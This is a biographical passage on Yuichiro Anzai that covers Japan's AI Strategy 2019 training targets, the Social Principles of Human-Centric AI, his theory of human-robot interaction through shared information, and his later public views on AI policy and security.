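Izumi had promised a new body under the chief cabinet secretary, the government's most senior coordinating minister, to join up six separate headquarters for innovation policy. The government set it up that summer, and the AI Strategy Implementation Council, again chaired by Anzai, became its expert group on AI. Experts presented a draft strategy on 15 March 2019, which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) released as *「AI戦略」（有識者提案）* (2019). They started from the 2017 roadmap and concentrated on what the state should do. They also proposed fundamentally reforming the three AI centres and aligning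 the centres' goals, staffing and research through a system built around the implementation council. That passage was still marked "under negotiation".

Ministers adopted the final version on 11 June 2019. In 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), or AI Strategy 2019, they acknowledged that Japan had fallen behind the United States and China, and they put education first. By 2025 all of the roughly one million people who leave upper secondary school each year should know the basics of data science and AI. The yearly targets for later stages were:

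| Group | People a year | How officials arrived at the number |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level | 500,000 | every university and technical college student in a year group |
| Applied level | 250,000 | about 160,000 students in science and medicine, plus 30 per cent of 370,000 in other subjects |
| Experts | 2,000 | set with Japan's 6,000 or so largest companies in mind |
| Top experts, among the 2,000 | 100 | set with Japan's 500 or so industries in mind |
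| Working adults | 1,000,000 | a quarter of the workforce over ten years, minus new graduates |

The figures for students follow from the size of each year group. The figures for experts are much weaker because they are based on the number of large companies, which is little guide to how many experts each company needs or could employ. In March the expert panel had not yet set a number for working adults, and the figure of one million appeared only in the final text.

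The strategy also contained at least part of the productivity measure that Anzai had asked for. In 2017 an hour of work in Japan produced goods and services worth 47.5 dollars, against 72.0 in the United States and 69.8 in Germany. Japan would need productivity growth of more than 6 per cent a year to catch up in about ten years. That would bring it to about 85 dollars an hour, which allows for growth in the other countries. The calculation does not show how much of the gap AI could close, which was what Anzai had wanted to know.

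To meet the student targets, the government planned to certify good courses, give universities that taught the subject preference for subsidies, and encourage employers to take the courses into account. Teaching was to include enough critical thinking that students would not accept an AI system's output without question.

The government carried out several of these measures. "Information I" became a compulsory subject in upper secondary schools in 2022, and the informatics paper was added to the Common Test in 2025. The education ministry certified the first basic courses in 2021 and the first applied ones in 2022, and hundreds of universities and colleges now have certified programmes. Progress towards the targets is harder to judge. Certification shows that students can take a suitable course, but not whether all 500,000 do so or what they learn. The expert targets are even harder to check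 because the strategy defined experts loosely, as people able to innovate and work at a world level.

The strategy also made the three centres' existing roles more ambitious and placed the centres at the core of a wider research network. The government updated the strategy in 2021 and again in April 2022, when it added the use of AI in pandemics and large disasters.

### The Social Principles

The government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, adopted in March 2019, came from a separate group set up by the AI Technology Strategy Council, which Anzai chaired. Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories was his deputy. It first met on 8 May 2018. The minutes of June 2018 show Anzai only receiving a progress report, on which nobody had a question, and this is no basis for crediting him with the text.

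Sudo's group wanted lasting principles that other countries could accept. Some members warned that nobody abroad would listen if Japan pushed its own industrial interests too hard. Others pointed out that a system trained on biased data gives biased results. The final principles cover human dignity, education, privacy, security, competition, fairness and transparency, and innovation. Ministers based AI Strategy 2019 on the group's three underlying values (dignity, diversity and sustainability). The experts had built their March draft on respect for human beings, sustainability and diversity. Under the first, they added that people should not come to rely too heavily on AI or fall under its control.

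### The bodies that followed

Anzai was no longer the government's leading adviser on AI by May 2023 at the latest. That month, as ministers tried to respond to ChatGPT and similar systems, the government formed a new AI Strategy Council under Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo. In early 2025 this council and a study group working with it recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action by companies, and adding new rules only where these fell short.

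Parliament passed Japan's first general law on AI on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Its main purpose is to promote research and use. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law contains no fines. The law also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every cabinet minister belongs to. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted the first basic plan under the law. Ministers now have to agree on AI policy themselves. In 2016 Abe had given that task to a council of agency heads, university presidents and business representatives.

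## Later theory and public views on AI (2013–2026)

While Anzai chaired the first AI council, he was completing a theory of how people and machines interact. It drew on the robot research he had begun at Keio in the early 1990s. His interest in the subject was older than that research, and in the May 2017 lecture he included work from Hokkaido University in 1986 on using ordinary language with computers. That October he quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "Full automatic is easy. Including a human makes it much more difficult."

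### Interaction through shared information

In his October lecture, Anzai illustrated interaction between people with a matchmaking event and a busy pedestrian crossing. People can interact without exchanging messages, though communication is often described as such an exchange. When two strangers meet on a narrow pavement, for example, each may simply guess where the other is heading and move over.

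He set out the theory in *The Theory of Interaction by Information Sharing* (2017). Each participant, human or machine, has goals and adapts to its situation. It infers its partner's goals, those of any third parties, and even its own, which people often discover only as they go along. It combines these into one goal, then changes its internal state to make that goal easier to reach. For Anzai, interaction consists of these internal processes.

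In Anzai's diagrams, IA(*t*) is the information in agent A at time *t*, IB(*t*) is the same for agent B, and each influences the other. For larger groups he added terms such as IAB(*t*) and IA(BC)(*t*). IAB(*t*) can naturally be read as what A thinks B knows, and IA(BC)(*t*) as what A thinks B and C share. Both are A's estimates, so A can be wrong about what is shared.

Philosophers and game theorists often use a stricter idea, common knowledge. For a fact to be common knowledge, A and B must both know it, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. No real agent can check an endless series. Anzai's theory requires only each agent's own inference, but two agents can therefore both be sure they agree and be mistaken.

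The number of possible estimates also grows quickly. If A keeps one for every individual and every possible group among *n* agents, it needs 2ⁿ − 1, which is three for two agents (A, B and the pair), seven for three and 1,023 for ten. Nobody at a crossing keeps track of that many, so an agent has to select among them.

### A robot, a person and a table

Suppose a robot, A, and a person, B, are carrying a table into the next room. B wants it under the window and assumes A knows this, but A assumes anywhere in the room will do. Their composite goals differ, although both are confident that they agree.

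Once through the door, A begins to lower its end, and B pulls to the left. A did not expect the pull, so it revises its estimate of what B wants. It detects a window on the left, infers that the table should go there, and adopts a new composite goal. It keeps hold of the table and turns. B feels the table move, infers that A has understood, and stops pulling. The two composite goals now match, though neither agent has had direct access to the other's and the only signals between them were the pull and the table's movement.

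If a colleague then tries to leave the room, A also has this third party's goal to consider. Its composite goal becomes letting the colleague out and then putting the table under the window.

Anzai grouped the internal mechanisms that an agent needs for this under the name GRAMES, from their English initials. In the example, they could work as follows:

| Mechanism | Possible role in carrying the table |
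|---|---|
| Goal-directed mechanisms | keep the destination in view and plan the steps towards it |
| Reward systems | register that following the pull worked, which makes it likelier next time |
| Attention systems | pick out the pull from everything else the agent senses |
| Motivational mechanisms | keep the agent at the task when it could do something else |
| Mechanisms for emotion | produce alarm if the table suddenly slips |
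| Social information processing | work out from the pull what the partner wants |

A robot built only to carry tables might manage with the first and third. The others matter when it must work with a partner over time, learn from the experience and cope with surprises. Anzai presented the theory in May 2017 as an example of where AI research could go, when most attention was on deep learning.

He related the theory to studies in developmental science and cognitive neuroscience, and to his own laboratory's work with robots. The humanoid robot that pretended to listen to directions fits the theory well, because the speaker could judge only from its behaviour what it had taken in.

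The theory is so general that it is hard to test. Almost any encounter can be described in terms of inferred goals, even a chess game, in which each player infers the other's goal in order to defeat it. The composite goal in chess would have to be something like winning despite the opponent's plans, and it is unclear what the idea of sharing adds. The 1979 theory of learning by doing made a more definite claim, which Anzai and Simon could test by comparing their program's sequence of strategies with a person's. A similar test of the later theory would need a program that predicts when two partners will misunderstand each other and how they will recover.

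### From cognitive science to philosophy

Anzai earned a doctorate in philosophy from Keio in 2018 with a dissertation on the relationship between cognitive science and epistemology, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Yuichiro Anzai*. In 2021 Keio University Press published his *Learning and Interaction From Cognitive Theories to Epistemology*, a 1,197-page book in English with three chapters, on learning, interaction and epistemology.

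According to the bookseller honto's contents list, the book's first chapter returns to learning by doing. The second covers 25 years of research on human-robot interaction, including PRIME, a project on robots and computers that share a physical setting with people. It also considers the implications of that research for the 2017 theory. In the third, Anzai argues for what he calls "process-oriented constructivism". Constructivists hold that people build their knowledge of the world instead of receiving a copy of it. Anzai emphasizes the process of building, which he ties to an agent's goals and strategies.

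Late in the 1979 Tower of Hanoi session, for example, the woman began to treat a stack of disks as one object. She now represented the same puzzle in a way that better suited her goal. Much of what she learned was knowledge of how to do something, which philosophers distinguish from knowledge that something is true. Anzai discusses this "knowledge-how" in the same chapter, along with a corresponding "belief-how".

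He also asks why an agent that has goals and adapts can count as a knower. If those two properties are enough, some machines qualify as well as people. One difficulty with basing epistemology on psychology is that psychologists explain how someone came to hold a belief, while philosophers also want to know whether the belief is justified. A psychologist can trace how the woman found her rule for the first move, but it takes mathematics to show that the rule is right. Anzai's chapter covers both the prospects and the limits of a scientific epistemology.

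### Carnegie Mellon, 2013

Anzai commented publicly on the social effects of computing before he chaired any AI council. On 14 November 2013, as president of JSPS, he joined a panel at Carnegie Mellon marking the inauguration of the university's new president, Subra Suresh. He expected data science to shape a society based on big data, and said this was an opportunity to think seriously about ethics, security and privacy and to put them into practice. He also wanted "stabilization mechanisms" to protect human values and sustainable growth, but did not specify any in his summary.

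He ended by comparing speeds: "Technology fast, Business fast, Science modest, Policy slow?" By 2018 he was making much the same complaint about Japanese ministries, with less doubt.

### The AI boom, 2017

In the October 2017 lecture, Anzai found seven similarities between the AI boom of the time and earlier ones. People underestimated human intelligence and singled out AI from the technologies around it. Estimates of its economic effect depended heavily on what they counted as AI. Learning took a long time, hardware was the main bottleneck, and the public did not understand this. Finally, many people who had joined the boom suddenly began to hold forth on what AI is, why humans are superior, or AI as a "threat to humans".

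In his last point, Anzai was as impatient with people who insisted on human superiority as with those who warned of a threat, and he did not discuss whether any particular warning was correct. Elsewhere in the lecture, he listed clearing up misunderstandings about AI among measures to support the technology.

He also listed seven differences. Nobody could yet see the limits of machine learning, and machines had outperformed humans at certain narrow tasks. Many other digital technologies were available to support AI, AI suited the growing use of big data and connected devices, and people expected to apply it much more widely. Ethics and regulation had become practical problems in research and in use. The boom was also partly the strategy of large American companies. Anzai thought these companies and decades of general progress in computing had contributed as much to the boom as deep learning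 had.

Anzai deliberately defined AI narrowly, as a technology for finding nearly correct solutions to NP-complete problems. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds an answer quickly. One example is deciding whether a delivery van can visit a set of towns within a given distance. The definition recalls Simon's view that people settle for a good enough answer, and it avoids the question of whether machines think.

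The lecture closed with a "half-century rule" about how long new technology takes to change society. Anzai's examples give the following intervals:

| Innovation | Later event | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg's printing (1439) | Luther's Reformation (1517) | 78 |
| Transcontinental railway (1869) | First World War (1914) | 45 |
| Structure of DNA (1953) | genetically modified tomato (1994) | 41 |
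| Dartmouth conference on AI (1956) | deep learning (2006) | 50 |
| ARPANET computer network (1969) | commercial internet (about 1995) | 26 |

The average is 48 years, but it depends on which events one picks, and the intervals range from 26 to 78 years. The links also differ in kind: commercial networks grew directly out of ARPANET, while the railway was at most a distant part of the background to the war. The list is more useful as a reminder that large effects can arrive late than as a way to predict them.

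Anzai applied the pattern to current technology, which he expected to transform industry and employment. He named two dangers to overcome: the social instability that comes from combining information technology with capitalism, and the combination of information technology with terrorism. He proposed joining interaction technology to a new kind of communication in society to reach Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that combines digital and physical systems to meet social needs. This gave his own field of research a large political task. Better interaction might help people cooperate, but it is much less clear how it would spread the gains of automation or prevent terrorism.

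### The UN panel and the Oxford commission

In July 2018 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and the Alibaba founder Jack Ma. Anzai was a member, according to his profile from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, was not binding on governments. It recommended that every adult have affordable access to digital networks by 2030. On AI, the panel said that developers should design autonomous systems so that people can explain their decisions and answer for how the systems are used, and that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. It also proposed a global commitment on digital trust and security and offered three models for international cooperation, one of them a stronger version of the UN's existing Internet Governance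 Forum.

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance had a narrower subject, governments' own use of AI. The University of Oxford's Internet Institute set it up in 2020, with Anzai as a commissioner. That December, the commission published four principles for public bodies. They should design systems with everyone affected in mind, know enough about the technology to buy it well, introduce it for a clear purpose, and remain accountable for it once it is in use.

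Anzai's individual contribution to either body is not publicly known. His membership suggests that he broadly accepted the results, but it does not show that he chose the wording.

### Ethics within the strategy

Anzai addressed AI ethics himself in 2021, while he still chaired the government's AI Strategy Implementation Council. According to *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), he described work on the "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI) of AI as a key means of achieving the national strategy's four objectives: training people, using AI in industry, building a sustainable and diverse society, and leading international research networks.

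*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* strongly criticizes the Japanese government's use of the ELSI approach. The study draws on official documents and interviews with three members of the committees that drafted ethical principles. It argues that officials treat ethics as something to add after engineers have chosen their goals, mainly so that the public will accept the results. It also finds that the principles had no means of enforcement and largely failed to address discrimination.

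The criticism is of the government's whole approach, and a brief report of Anzai's remarks is not enough to tell how far it applies to him. Still, at Carnegie Mellon in 2013 he had spoken of ethics as a way to protect human values, while in 2021 he presented it as a means to a strategy's objectives. The two views are compatible as long as the objectives are sound, but the second gives ethicists less room to object to the objectives themselves.

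### The Tokyo Foundation and national security

In December 2020 Anzai became executive director and chief executive of the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. In a July 2022 speech, published that October as *A New Vision for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research*, he admitted that he had at first been unsure what he could contribute among so many political scientists and economists. Then he remembered that Simon had begun in political science and the study of city government, and had come to AI through research on how organizations make decisions. Under Anzai the foundation reorganized its research into 28 programmes in five fields, including the digital transformation of society. The programmes began in October 2021.

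The speech contains his fullest known comments on AI and power. He argued that "data capitalism" was replacing industrial capitalism and that whoever controlled data would control the economy, government and the world. He also discussed AI in war, citing the drones used in the 2020 conflict between Azerbaijan and Armenia. He said Japan had to ask whether it should depend entirely on other countries for the chips that AI requires. The economy ministry had one high-performance computing centre for AI, and he wanted several.

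His claim about data is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech. If data alone gave control, shortages of chips and skilled people would matter less than he said they did. Anzai called the lack of skilled people, users as well as researchers, the biggest obstacle to progress in AI. Most Japanese computer science graduates went to work for technology suppliers, so their customers, including government bodies, tended to leave everything to the supplier. The Oxford commission's advice on buying AI addresses the same weakness. He also complained that governments and companies wanted quick results so as not to "miss the boat", and neglected basic research and training.

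He was more reserved about military research. The education ministry, which receives about half of the government's science budget, had kept its science policy away from defence, and many academics were reluctant to work on weapons. Anzai said that national security and science policy were now inseparable, but he left open what universities should do. He thought few members of the public knew about the issue and wanted think tanks to give them unbiased information. According to the 2023 study, a member of the group behind Japan's Social Principles said the group had discussed a ban on military AI, then dropped it because it was politically sensitive and might prevent international agreement.

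He also drew on his experience during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he advised the Cabinet Office on AI and data science. He said many public bodies had worked hard but kept information to themselves and did not form one system. The skills he wanted in policy researchers included using data without trusting it blindly.

### The lecture of 2025 and recent posts

On 16 June 2025 Anzai lectured to the Asiatic Society of Japan, a learned society in Tokyo, for listeners with little or no knowledge of AI. In the synopsis the society published, *Living in the Age of AI*, he compared the impact of AI, the internet and other digital technologies to that of the Industrial Revolution. He expected AI to affect almost everything, including national security, employment, the law, education and how people deal with moral questions. As in 2017, he treated AI as one part of a wider technological change.

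The comparison shows how large a change he had in mind, but not who would gain or lose from it. The Industrial Revolution eventually made people much richer, but it also destroyed trades and brought decades of hardship for many workers. The synopsis contains no forecast for jobs or proposal for regulation.

Anzai has made no known public statement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether people could lose control of it, or how to make AI systems pursue what people intend (the alignment problem). He is also not known to have set out a detailed view of generative AI. His 2017 remark about talk of a "threat to humans" came before generative AI was in wide use and is too brief to show what he thinks about any of these questions.

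The think tank, now called the Tokyo Foundation, lists Anzai as a former executive director. In June 2025, the Asiatic Society of Japan described him as executive academic adviser and professor emeritus at Keio and senior adviser to JSPS.
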